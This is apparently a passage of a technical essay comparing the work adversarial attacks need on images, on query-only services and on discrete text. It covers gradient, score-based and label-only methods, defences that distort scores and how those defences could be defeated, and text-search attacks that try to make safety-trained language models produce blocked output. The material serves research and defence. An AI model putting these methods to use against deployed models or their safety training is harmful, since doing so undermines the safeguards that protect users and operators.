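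With such a high density, the bound guarantees nothing unless π times the mean squared change exceeds λ. For the seed photographs at 32 pixels, the attacker would have to change a typical value by half its range, which would ruin the picture. At 96 pixels, the change would have to be 96% of the range. Real attacks need a mean squared change of 10^-4 or less, where the formula gives a probability below zero and is therefore uninformative.

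The volume estimates are rough because altered copies of a few hundred pictures don't show the full variety of a class. But even if λ were a thousand times smaller, the bound would still be vacuous for these attacks. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the related objection that concentration arguments assume most points of a class lie near its boundary, but natural images might all lie near the centre.

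A vacuous bound means that the theorem can't explain why the networks of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues became more vulnerable as the images got larger. It doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because the classes would also have to be far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this generally intractable to check for real images.

### Geometry, data or the network

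Researchers disagree about what explains adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues propose that they result from the geometry of high-dimensional data combined with a small rate of ordinary errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, presents the sphere theorem as a warning but expresses doubt that it alone explains practical adversarial examples. Shafahi and colleagues argue, despite their own theorem, that the main cause is the distribution of the data rather than its dimension.

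Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, also attribute adversarial examples to the data. They show that standard datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but can be disrupted by small perturbations. A network trained only for accuracy tends to learn these patterns because they improve its accuracy. This could explain why classifiers were so fragile on ResynthDB, since telling image generators apart probably depends on faint traces. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that image size may have a stronger effect when the model has to rely on weak cues.

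Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that if vulnerability grows with resolution, something must be wrong with the networks, because higher resolution adds information and should make classification easier. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also focuses on the networks, specifically on the shape of the regions they assign to each class. In a simplified model with 3,072 input values, two random points are typically about 23 units apart. A random point is about 22 units from a class region that extends in only a few dimensions, but only about 7 units from one that extends in all of them. If a network's class regions extend in too many dimensions, every picture is therefore close to a wrong class.

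The pixel-copying experiments are the best evidence because they change the dimension without changing the content. Vulnerability grew with dimension after ordinary training but stopped growing after PGD training or weight decay. If high dimension alone caused the growth, changing the training should not have stopped it. The question is still open for sharper photographs, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also leave it open. Vulnerability grew on these photographs even in networks trained on adversarial examples, and more detail may bring more fragile patterns.

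### The number of gradients

None of these studies measures how the number of gradients depends on resolution, and a search of arXiv found no study that does so while keeping the content of the pictures fixed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 steps per picture and stopped at the first wrong label, but they don't report how many steps the search took at each image size. They also tuned the step size to find small perturbations, and finding those usually takes more steps than finding any perturbation within a set size limit.

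The enlarged digits give indirect evidence that the search costs almost the same at any input dimension. Galloway and colleagues used 100 steps at every image size. Going from 28 to 84 pixels per side increased the number of input values ninefold, from 784 to 7,056, but the same 100 steps did more damage in the networks without weight decay. In the networks with weight decay, they did about the same damage at 56 and 84 pixels. By comparison, if a key grew from 784 to 7,056 bits, an attacker with a fixed number of guesses would be 2^6,272 times less likely to find it.

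In tests on enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a nearly linear relation between a network's average gradient norm and its vulnerability, so the slope at the starting point remains informative as images get larger. The relation was the same at 32, 64 and 128 pixels per side and slightly weaker at 256. At 256 pixels, the gradients around a picture were on average about twice as large as at the picture itself, so the curvature helped the attacker. However, these tests allowed only very small changes to each picture.

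Going from 64 to 400 pixels gives an image 39 times as many values. Judging roughly from the l2 lengths for the sharper photographs, the search would take 1.3 to 2.7 times as many steps if a gradient stays reliable over the same l2 distance at every size.

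## Attackers who see only the model's outputs

Many companies offer models as online services without releasing the weights, so outside attackers can only send queries and see the outputs. If the service returns scores, an attacker can compute the loss from them, but each query gives only one loss value, while a backward pass would give the slope of the loss along each of the d input dimensions.

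Finite differences would still recover the whole gradient, but the number of queries would grow with the input dimension, reaching 150,529 for an ImageNet picture. Most attackers need far fewer, because a small part of the gradient is often enough.

### Slopes in random directions

Instead of testing one input value at a time, query-only attackers often change all of them together. Let u be a list of d random numbers, each from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and let μ be a small step size. The attacker queries the model at x and at x + μu, then computes

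[L(x + μu) − L(x)]/μ × u

The fraction is the slope of the loss along u. Multiplying it by u gives an estimate of the gradient, as a list of d numbers. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a widely used estimator in attacks on models that return scores. Such methods are called zeroth-order because they use the function's values and no derivatives.

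The estimate is correct on average. Suppose an input has two values with slopes 3 and −1, so the gradient is (3, −1). In the direction (1, 1) the loss has a slope of 2, so the estimate is (2, 2). In the direction (1, −1) the slope is 4, so the estimate is (4, −4). Neither estimate is close to the gradient, but their average equals it. If μ is not tiny, the average is instead the gradient of a smoothed loss, as Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*. The smoothed loss at each point is an average of the real loss over nearby points.

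A single estimate is very noisy, and the noise grows with dimension. For small μ, its average squared length is (d + 2)‖g‖², where g is the true gradient. Almost all of that length is in directions that do nothing for the attacker, who has to take short steps to keep the loss's curvature from cancelling the gain. If the loss is L₁-smooth, a step of size η along the estimate raises it on average by at least

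η‖g‖² − ½L₁η²(d + 2)‖g‖²

The best choice of η is 1/(L₁(d + 2)), which guarantees an average rise of ‖g‖²/(2L₁(d + 2)). A step along the true gradient guarantees ‖g‖²/(2L₁), so the query-only attacker needs d + 2 times as many steps for the same guarantee. An attack on an ImageNet picture that takes 100 gradient steps would take about 15 million random steps of two queries each. Computing 100 full gradients by finite differences would take half as many queries.

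Averaging over several random directions before each step makes the estimate more accurate but uses more queries per step. For any number of directions up to d, replacing one gradient step takes roughly d to 2d queries in total.

The guarantee is weaker for losses with kinks. Javeri and colleagues derive a bound that assumes only a limit on the function's steepness, and in it the number of steps grows as d³. This makes the bound almost 118,000 times larger for ImageNet pictures than for CIFAR-10 pictures. But it is an upper limit, like the bounds for gradient descent, and real attacks on networks with many kinks use far fewer queries.

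### How much of the gradient an attack needs

Assume again that the loss is linear. The attacker queries the original picture and then tests q random directions at right angles to each other. This reveals the part of the gradient that lies in those q directions and nothing about the rest. With an l2 budget, a step along the known part typically gains √(q/d) of the best possible gain. To reach a share r of the best gain, the attacker therefore needs about

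q = r²d

queries. If the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction, choosing each query in light of the earlier answers doesn't help, because those answers carry no information about untested directions. The formula also agrees with the √(d/m) rule of Fawzi and colleagues for perturbations built from m random directions.

This table sets the number of queries beside the key that would be as hard to guess as a perturbation chosen blindly.

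| Share of the best gain needed (r) | Queries, CIFAR-10 | Queries, ImageNet | Key for a blind guess, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 | 135 | 98 bits |
| 10% | 31 | 1,505 | 1,086 bits |
| 50% | 768 | 37,632 | 27,146 bits |

With scores, each extra bit of the equivalent key costs the attacker only about 1.4 more queries.

For a fixed r, the number of queries is proportional to d. But r changes with image size if the budget limits the change per value. The l2 length of that budget grows as √d, while the length of a damaging perturbation stayed the same in the one-unit example, so there r falls as 1/√d and r²d stays constant. Damaging perturbations did get somewhat longer for the sharper photographs that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested. For those photographs, the formula gives roughly 2 to 7 times as many queries at 400 pixels per side as at 64, although there are 39 times as many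 values.

### Attacks that use scores

The first well-known attack of this type was ZOO, which Chen and colleagues published in 2017. It estimated slopes from small changes in the scores. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) reports that ZOO outperformed earlier attacks that relied on a substitute model.

In 2018, Ilyas, Engstrom and others applied natural evolution strategies, a method that averages many random changes to the current picture, giving more weight to those with better scores. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, write this as the average of f(x + σξ)ξ over many random directions ξ, where f is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, x is the current picture and σ is the step size. This is the estimator above without subtracting the score at x. Subtracting it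 leaves the average unchanged but removes a lot of noise, because otherwise each random direction is multiplied by the whole score, when only the small change in the score is informative.

Square Attack (2020) changes a randomly placed square of the picture and keeps the change if the loss gets worse for the model, without estimating a gradient. Javeri and colleagues ran it on undefended networks, limiting it to 1,000 queries and to changing each value by at most 5% of its range. It fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 99.4% of pictures and an ImageNet network on 99.5%. Successful attacks took 112 queries on average for CIFAR-10 and 134 for ImageNet.

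So an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values but needed only 1.2 times as many queries. The r²d formula predicts this for a fixed change per value if damaging perturbations have about the same l2 length at both sizes. The comparison isn't a clean test of the formula, because the networks differed and squares are a much better guess than random noise.

### Attacks that use only labels

HopSkipJump (2020) uses only the model's labels. The attacker starts with an input that the model already labels wrongly, such as a different photograph, and moves it towards the original picture until the label is about to change back. At that boundary, even a tiny random change can flip the label. The attacker tries many random changes and adds up their directions, with a plus sign for those that give a wrong label and a minus sign for the others. The sum points roughly along the gradient.

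Replacing each slope with its sign loses little information. At a flat boundary, the attacker needs π/2 (about 1.6) times as many queries to reach the same accuracy. The attacker also has to find the boundary again after every move, which takes more queries. Javeri and colleagues note that label-only attacks are often less efficient than attacks that use scores.

The same signed sum works against a system that isn't a classifier. In *The Cost of Compression*, Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) use it to attack linear sketches, which multiply a long list of numbers by a fixed table to compress it to k numbers. Some programs use sketches to estimate the original list's length as a vector. An attacker who ignores the answers when choosing inputs needs a number of queries exponential in k to find an input with a badly wrong estimate. Ahmadian and colleagues instead send random noise, ask only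 whether the length is above or below a threshold, and add up the noise with signs given by the answers. This takes about k² queries, ignoring constants and logarithms, even though each answer is a single bit.

### Testing pixels one by one

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, returned to testing each part of the picture separately. A pixel has three colour values, and adding ε to or subtracting it from each gives eight combinations. The attack tries all eight, keeps the best one if it brings the picture closer to a wrong label, and moves on to the next pixel. One pass through the picture takes 8,192 queries for CIFAR-10 and 401,408 for ImageNet.

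Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 pictures from each dataset, with a maximum change of 4/255, or 1.6% of the range. The average query counts in this table come from runs with the largest limits they tried, which were 20,000, 100,000 and 400,000 queries for the three sizes.

| Pixels per side | Average queries | Share of pixels this covers | Success with the largest limit | Success with a limit of 20,000 |
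|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (CIFAR-10) | 1,997 | 24% | 100% | 100% |
| 64 (ImageNet) | 3,259 | 10% | 100% | 98.8% |
| 224 (ImageNet) | 23,003 | 6% | 99.9% | 60.0% |

The largest pictures had 49 times as many pixels as the smallest but needed only about 12 times as many queries. If r falls as 1/√d, the attacker has to change a smaller share of the pixels in larger pictures, and the number of queries should grow about 7-fold, compared with 49-fold if the share stayed fixed. The measured growth lies between these two predictions. The comparison is rough because the CIFAR-10 target was a WideResNet with ten classes and the ImageNet target was a ResNet-50 with a thousand.

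GreedyPixel used many more queries than Square Attack in the tests by Javeri and colleagues, partly because it was allowed to change each value only about a third as much. It also tests values one at a time and can use only those it has tested, so testing a tenth of them gives about 10% of the best gain. Random directions give weak information about every value at once, so the attacker can change all of them by the full amount allowed. Reaching 10% of the best gain on an ImageNet picture takes about 15,000 queries with single-value tests, compared with about 1,500 with random directions. But GreedyPixel leaves most pixels unchanged, and in one study 30 participants judged 49 of 50 of its ImageNet pictures to be indistinguishable from the originals.

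Wang and colleagues also ran a white-box version that uses the target's gradient only to decide which pixels to test first. They compared it with APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. Both attacks succeeded on at least 99.9% of pictures.

| Target | White-box GreedyPixel | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.2 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
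| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 63.4 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 26.2 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

Testing pixels was slightly faster than following gradients on the small pictures, but took 9 to 33 times as long on the large ones. The time for testing pixels grew 18-fold from CIFAR-10 to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, while APGD's grew 1.5-fold. The change of network affects both increases, but the attacks within each row ran on the same network, so comparing them shows what the attacker gains by using all the slopes together.

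### Searching in fewer directions

The r²d formula assumes that the attacker has no idea where the gradient points. Real gradients have some structure, and attackers can use it to search in fewer directions.

An attacker can sometimes save queries by building the perturbation at low resolution. If the attacker divides an ImageNet picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and changes each block uniformly, there are 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 numbers to choose instead of 150,528. This saves queries only if more of the gradient lies in these coarse patterns than would by chance. About one eighth of a random gradient's length would lie in them, and the loss of gain would cancel the saving from the smaller search. If half the gradient's length lies in them, the attacker needs one sixteenth as many queries but can never exceed half of the best gain. Wang and colleagues similarly object that attacks that change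 whole regions can miss perturbations that a search over single pixels would find.

The attacker can also reuse old queries. The gradient changes little over a short step, so slopes measured at one point are still useful at the next. Qiu and colleagues store recent queries and use all of them in each new estimate. Bandits, a 2019 attack, uses both the similarity of neighbouring pixels and the similarity of successive gradients.

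A third approach is to use the gradient of a surrogate, a similar model whose weights the attacker has. If the surrogate's gradient is only weakly aligned with the target's, with a cosine of 0.1 between them, following it still achieves 10% of the best possible gain without any queries. An attacker without a surrogate would need about 1,500 queries to do as well on an ImageNet picture but only 31 on a CIFAR-10 picture, so a mediocre surrogate saves more queries on larger inputs.

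In tests by Wang and colleagues, success depended strongly on the surrogate. Three attacks that used only a surrogate fooled the ImageNet ResNet-50 on 8% to 20% of pictures, and VGG-19 on 37% to 48%. The success rate of one of them, DeCoWA, rose from 8% to 94.9% on the ResNet-50 when the surrogate was the target itself. Wang and colleagues chose surrogates trained on adversarial examples because these suited GreedyPixel, and they gave competing attacks the same surrogates, which may have put those attacks at a disadvantage.

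GreedyPixel uses the surrogate only to choose the order in which it changes pixels, and tests every change on the target. Against the ResNet-50, with a limit of 20,000 queries, it succeeded on 54.9% of pictures when the order was random, 60.0% when it came from a surrogate, and 86.1% when it came from the target's own gradient.

### Distorting the scores

A company can make these attacks harder by returning slightly false scores. Many defences add random noise to the input or output, but an attacker can average the noise away with more queries. More recent defences distort the scores in a fixed way, so repeating a query returns the same scores.

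Adversarial Attack on Attackers, a defence from 2022, changes the model's scores so that an attacker's progress often looks like failure. Fu and colleagues defeated it by modifying Square Attack to reverse direction after 23 attempts without improvement and start accepting changes that seem to make things worse. On a WideResNet for ImageNet, the modified attack reduced accuracy from 73.4% to 22.2% for one version of the defence and from 52.4% to 36.8% for another.

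Their own proposal, Dashed Line Defense, distorts the margin, the gap between the highest score and the second highest. An attacker tries to lower the margin to zero, where the label changes. The defence divides the possible margins into intervals of length 6. Within each interval, it assigns some margins to an upper branch, where the reported margin falls as the true margin falls, and others to a lower branch, where the reported margin rises instead. Once a search lands on the lower branch, small improvements appear to make the attack worse. Reversing direction doesn't help, because the branches alternate in narrow strips.

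With no defence, Square Attack reduced the accuracy of three ImageNet networks to 1.6%, 3.1% and 15.1%, using up to 2,500 queries per picture. With the defence, accuracy stayed at 72.3%, 76.4% and 91.0%. Fu and colleagues then tried three adapted versions of the attack. The most effective sometimes accepted a worse candidate to escape traps, and reduced accuracy to 60.9%, 66.3% and 81.4%.

The adapted attack is a weak test of the defence. It leaves even undefended networks with 58.1%, 61.5% and 78.0% accuracy, so the defence added only 3 to 5 points against it. An attacker could also adapt more directly. With the settings in these tests, a true margin of 8 becomes 9.2 on the upper branch and 7.2 on the lower one. The lower branch covers the bottom 30% of the reported values in each interval, and the upper branch covers the rest. An attacker who knows the interval length and this percentage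 can therefore tell which branch a reported margin came from and calculate the true margin from a single query. None of the tested attacks did this. The defence relies on keeping those two numbers secret, and an attacker could perhaps estimate them from jumps in the scores.

Javeri and colleagues use the model's gradients to choose the distortion. For each query, their Gradient Confusion Defense looks for scores that would steer an attacker as far as possible from the true gradient, while limiting the total change in the scores and keeping the same top label. This adds about 15% to the model's response time. With a limit of 1,000 queries, the defense reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.9% to 33.8% on a vision transformer for ImageNet.

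It is not clear why the defence works so well. Across 100 queries on each of ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the direction suggested by the false scores was on average only 25 to 28 degrees away from the true one. A step at that angle still achieves about 89% of the gain from a step in the true direction. Yet most attacks failed, and those that succeeded on CIFAR-10 took only 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without the defence. This suggests the attack usually either succeeds almost immediately or gets stuck, and an attacker who understood why might find a way around the defence.

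The study tested two adapted attacks. One averaged ten answers to each query, which is useless against a defence that always gives the same answer to the same query. The other reversed direction when it stopped making progress. Against the vision transformer, they succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of pictures, both below the 33.8% for ordinary Square Attack under an l-infinity budget. The results show that the defence blocks several existing attacks within 1,000 queries, but they don't show how well it would resist an attack designed specifically for it.

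Both 2026 defences leave the top label unchanged to preserve the model's accuracy. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence therefore has no effect on label-only attacks. Gradient Confusion Defense has no effect on them either, since an attacker who ignores the scores gets the same answers as from the undefended model.

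## Text and other inputs that cannot be changed by small amounts

The attacks on images all rely on changing pixel values slightly, which text does not allow. A text model receives its input as a list of tokens, which may be characters, words or pieces of words. An attacker can replace a token, but cannot move it 1% of the way from "good" to "terrific".

Text can't be changed by small amounts, so an attacker has to search over combinations of tokens. If the attacker can choose 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^94 possible strings, but only 20 × 49,999, or about a million, ways to replace a single token. If the effects of replacements added up, the attacker could test each of the million with one forward pass and find the best string by picking the best token for each position. A gradient can reduce the number of tests, because one backward pass gives an estimate of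 the effect of every replacement.

### A million estimates from one backward pass

A one-hot vector represents a token as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The token's own entry is 1 and all the others are 0. With a vocabulary of 50,000, 20 tokens become a million numbers. The model multiplies each one-hot vector by a table, which picks out the token's embedding, a shorter list of numbers that represents the token in the rest of the network. The multiplication also works for entries between 0 and 1, although no text corresponds to them. The loss therefore has a slope for every entry, including those of tokens that are not in the text.

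Replacing token a with token b lowers a's entry from 1 to 0 and raises b's from 0 to 1. The linear estimate of the change in loss is b's slope minus a's slope. Suppose an alphabet has three letters, the text is "ac", and a backward pass gives these slopes:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter (now a) | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Second letter (now c) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Changing the first letter to b should raise the loss by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and changing it to c should lower it by 0.6. For the second letter, the estimates are +0.2 for a and −0.2 for b. The attacker would try "bc" first.

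A program can get the same numbers without handling a million-entry input. It computes the gradient g with respect to the embedding at each position, and the estimate for a replacement is then

g·(e_b − e_a)

where e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the two tokens. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses this formula for a different purpose, choosing words that make a text less useful for training a copycat model. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, an embedding has 768 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Scoring every replacement at 20 positions takes about 770 million multiply-adds, less than half of what one forward pass on 20 tokens takes. So the first premise holds for text without any trouble.

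### HotFlip

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used this estimate to attack a classifier that reads news items character by character and sorts them into four topics. They measured perturbation size by the number of characters changed. Changing only the last letter of "mood" to a capital P switched the classifier's label for a story about Soweto from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%.

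One flip is often not enough, so the attack uses a beam search of width ten to build a sequence of flips. It computes a gradient, uses it to estimate the effect of every possible flip, and keeps the ten most promising altered texts. It then computes a new gradient for each of them and repeats. A sequence's score is the sum of the estimated effects of its flips, each calculated from the text just before that flip.

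For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, and a limit of 20 flips (10% of the characters), the beam search needs at most about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. Scoring every possible flip exactly at every stage would take about 2.8 million forward passes.

With the 10% budget, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only errors made with at least 90% confidence. With that threshold lowered to 50%, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. In a 200-character text, that is about eight flips and 80 gradients, roughly as much work as an image attack of 100 steps. An attacker who tried random character changes and watched the output did much worse.

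The attack produced far fewer examples when the tokens were words. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review also changes the correct label, so the result isn't an adversarial example. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and left common function words alone. Under these rules they found 41 adversarial examples with one or two replacements, which is 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. I think they found so few mainly because the rules removed most of the million candidate replacements before the search began.

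### Why the estimate is often wrong

The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that the estimate assumes that the loss is close to linear around the text and that all the other tokens stay the same.

The first assumption is doubtful because replacing a token moves the input a long way. If two embeddings have the same length and point in unrelated directions, the distance between them is about 1.4 times that length. Replacing one token out of 20 then moves the whole input by about 32% of its length. In the random networks that Bubeck and colleagues analysed, the step that flipped the label at ImageNet size was about 0.26% of the input's length. A slope that is reliable over a step that small may be useless for predicting the effect of replacing a token.

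A one-character typo can greatly change how a model represents a word. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words to "loral" in the classifier's internal representation were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the closest five.

The second assumption fails because words affect each other's meaning. In "the film was good", replacing "was" with "wasn't" makes the review negative, and so does replacing "good" with "bad". Adding the two separate effects would predict a very negative review, but making both replacements gives "the film wasn't bad", which is mildly positive. Recomputing the gradient after each replacement, as HotFlip does, accounts for the replacements already made, but a search that changes one token at a time can still miss a pair of replacements that works only together.

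The same difficulty arises with other discrete inputs. Each position in an RNA sequence holds one of four letters, so a sequence of 1,000 letters has only 3,000 possible single-letter substitutions, and a researcher can often run the model on each. In *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, Valencia and Hendrix (2023) wanted to estimate the effects of such changes with less computation, for a model that distinguishes protein-coding RNA from other RNA. They found efficient approximation difficult in this setting, and developed a method from a technique that averages gradients along a path instead of using the gradient at a single point.

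### Checking a shortlist

Because the estimates are unreliable, many attacks use them only to choose candidates. The attacker takes the replacements with the highest estimates, runs the model on each, and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Even a poor ranking can be useful, as long as a good replacement is among the candidates.

The table compares the work for 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000, assuming 100 rounds and a shortlist of 100. As before, a gradient counts as two or three forward passes.

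| Method | Forward passes per round | Forward passes for 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Test every replacement | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Gradient shortlist, then test | about 102 | about 10,200 |
| Gradient step on an image | 2 to 3 | 200 to 300 |

The shortlist reduces testing by a factor of nearly 10,000, but the attack still takes about 40 times as many passes as the image attack. Each round also changes less of the input, usually replacing one token, while a step on an ImageNet picture changes all 150,528 values.

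The attacker could make many replacements after computing one gradient. Ebrahimi and colleagues did this to generate adversarial examples quickly for training, flipping a fifth of the characters at once. Training on these examples reduced the success rate of the full beam search from 98% to 69%. They say the model remained vulnerable mainly because the beam search is a stronger attack than the one used in training.

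Extra rounds still help on larger text models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) added ten tokens to emails, film reviews and other texts, then used a gradient shortlist to improve those tokens, in some tests for up to 128 rounds. The success rate rose smoothly with computation, both for ordinary classifiers and for those trained on adversarial examples. On images, by contrast, Madry and colleagues saw the loss level off after a small number of steps.

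### Images and text in the same model

Some language models accept pictures as well as text, so researchers can compare the two kinds of input. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to make such models produce output that their safety training was meant to prevent. Attacks on the image succeeded every time within 500 gradient steps, while text searches against Vicuna, a safety-trained language model, succeeded at most 8% of the time. One of the picture-reading models used Vicuna to write its answers, so the difference can't come from the language model alone. The image attack was allowed to change the picture almost without limit, but the changes it made were small.

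The text attacks might have failed because no damaging string existed or because the search missed it. To tell these apart, Carlini and colleagues built test cases on GPT-2 that they knew had solutions, because they had already found one for each by trying up to a million strings. The task was to choose a few tokens earlier in the text so that the model would produce a particular harmless token whose probability was about one in a million. ARCA, a search that uses gradients to choose replacements, solved only 11.1% of the cases, and GBDA, a second gradient method, solved 3.1%.

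The test included only cases that brute force could solve, so brute force was certain to solve all of them. The comparison also doesn't give the methods equal computation. But it shows that the gradient methods of 2023 often missed solutions that random search could find, the reverse of what happens with images at moderate budgets. A failed attack on a text model was therefore weak evidence that the model was robust.

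*TIGER* (2026) describes the same contrast in another problem, that of reconstructing private training data from the weight gradients that a participant in shared training sends. Adjusting a guess until its gradients match the ones sent works well for images, but for text the guess must end up as real tokens, and direct optimisation often scales poorly to large language models.

### How the work grows with vocabulary and length

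The clearest recent measurements come from attempts to recover a hidden text, where only the exact text counts as success. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) recovered a prompt from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each position. Each hidden state depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it. An attacker who has these states can therefore find the tokens one at a time, in order, as with the login program that confirms each letter. For a 20-token GPT-2 prompt, this takes at most about a million tries.

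On 20-token prompts, trying tokens in random order took 3,890 seconds on average, while a gradient-guided order took 28 seconds. Both recovered every token. An earlier gradient method, which adjusts the whole prompt at once, ran for 6,133 seconds and recovered nothing. So feedback on each position made the search possible, and the gradient made it about 140 times faster.

The guided search still slowed down as the vocabulary grew. It tried about 61 tokens per position with Mistral (0.19% of 32,000) and about 270 with Llama (0.21% of about 128,000). The models are different, but the pattern is consistent with the gradient narrowing the search to a fixed share of the vocabulary. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) suggests why this might happen. Its method first uses gradients to find the best point in embedding space, whether or not a token lies there, and then tests the nearest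 real tokens with one forward pass each. The hard cases include tokens with many close neighbours, and a larger vocabulary is likely to have more such tokens.

Without feedback on each position, length matters much more. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tried to recover random inputs from the scores a model gave to possible next tokens. Their method, SODA, allows small steps by letting each position hold a weighted blend of all tokens. It uses the gradient to adjust the weights and regularly checks whether the highest-weighted tokens produce the right output. This table shows how often it recovered the whole input within 100,000 steps.

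| Model (vocabulary) | 4 tokens | 6 tokens | 7 tokens | 8 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M (50,257) | 99.4% | 95.9% | 86.7% | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2, smallest (50,257) | 97.3% | 76.2% | 29.4% | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B (151,936) | 74.1% | 14.0% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Skapars and colleagues conclude that the task gets harder with length "but not exponentially so". Their figures rule out the growth seen in key guessing. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible inputs by at least 50,257, so a brute-force search that found 96% of six-token inputs would find almost no seven-token ones in the same time. But the figures measure success within a fixed number of steps, and the success rate falls steeply enough that the work needed could still grow exponentially at a much lower rate, say a few-fold per token.

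Blending tokens worked much better than relying on the gradient at a real token. Across all input lengths up to ten tokens, SODA recovered 79.5% of inputs for TinyStories. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the shortlist method that Howe and colleagues used on classifiers, recovered 11.8% with similar computing time, and ARCA recovered 10.1%. When the attacker saw the output text but no scores, SODA recovered 3.6% and the other two methods recovered less.

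An attacker who only wants a wrong answer has an easier task, because many strings will do, and extra tokens add more of them. In the GPT-2 test cases, ARCA's success rate rose from 11.1% to 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Longer inputs can therefore help this attacker, as larger pictures often do. For text, a larger vocabulary barely increases the compute needed for a gradient, but it increases the compute needed for an attack, because the attacker has to check more candidates. The compute for an attack also rises with the number of tokens that have to change, and nobody seems to have measured how fast it rises when those tokens depend on each other.

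## Functions whose slope tells the attacker nothing

In text attacks, the gradient is unreliable but still narrows the search. For some functions, the gradient doesn't help at all, although computing it takes no more work than usual. If engineers could build such a function into a classifier, attacking the classifier might become as hard as guessing a cryptographic key.

### Multiplying 128 numbers

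The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Flipping any one bit changes the parity, and flipping a second bit changes it back. To extend parity to real inputs, write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, and multiply them:

f = x₁x₂…x_d

The product is +1 for an even number of 1s and −1 for an odd number. It is also defined for inputs between −1 and +1, so it has slopes.

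Suppose a function multiplies 128 inputs, each equal to 0.5. The slope for each input is the product of the other 127, which is 2^-127, or about 6 × 10^-39. Reverse mode computes all 128 slopes with fewer than 400 multiplications, so the gradient still takes little computation, but the slopes are too small to use directly. Raising every input to 1 would raise the product to 1, but the linear estimate gives an increase of only 2^-121. With 160 inputs, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would round the slopes to zero.

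An attacker can fix the size of the slopes by taking the logarithm of the product, which has a slope of 2 for every input. But rescaling doesn't help when the effects of the inputs aren't additive. If the first input is changed to −0.5, the product becomes negative, and an attacker who wants it to be positive only needs to change the sign of any one input. The slopes correctly show that moving any one input towards zero raises the product, but they all have the same size, so a gradient step moves all 128 inputs towards zero by the same amount. No step length makes the product positive, because a short step changes no signs and a step past zero changes all 128, an even number, which leaves the product negative.

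Gradient steps fail on parity, but parity is about as fragile as a function can be, because an attacker who ignores the gradient and moves one input past zero succeeds on the first try.

### Learning an unknown parity

Parity is much harder to learn from examples than to attack. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) labelled d-bit strings by whether a randomly chosen subset of the bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. They trained a network on these strings with one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs, which is enough to compute any such parity. At around d = 30, its accuracy was still no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

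Training follows the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that this gradient is almost the same whichever subset is the right one. There are 2^d subsets, and the variance of the gradient across them is at most

G²/2^d

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. At d = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset typically has a size of at most G/32,768.

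Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. Adjusting a weight changes the network's outputs in some pattern across the strings. The squared correlations between that pattern and all 2^d parities have a limited sum, so its squared correlation with the right parity is tiny on average.

The limit applies to gradients averaged over all strings. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient training can learn parities in time polynomial in d if it uses small enough batches and starts from specially prepared weights. Solving a system of linear equations also finds the subset, without any gradients.

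The attacker's problem differs from training because the function is already fixed and the relevant slopes are with respect to the input. An attacker who knows the subset can flip any bit in it to change the output. That a function is hard to train by gradient descent is therefore no evidence that the finished function is hard to attack.

### Slopes that are only hidden

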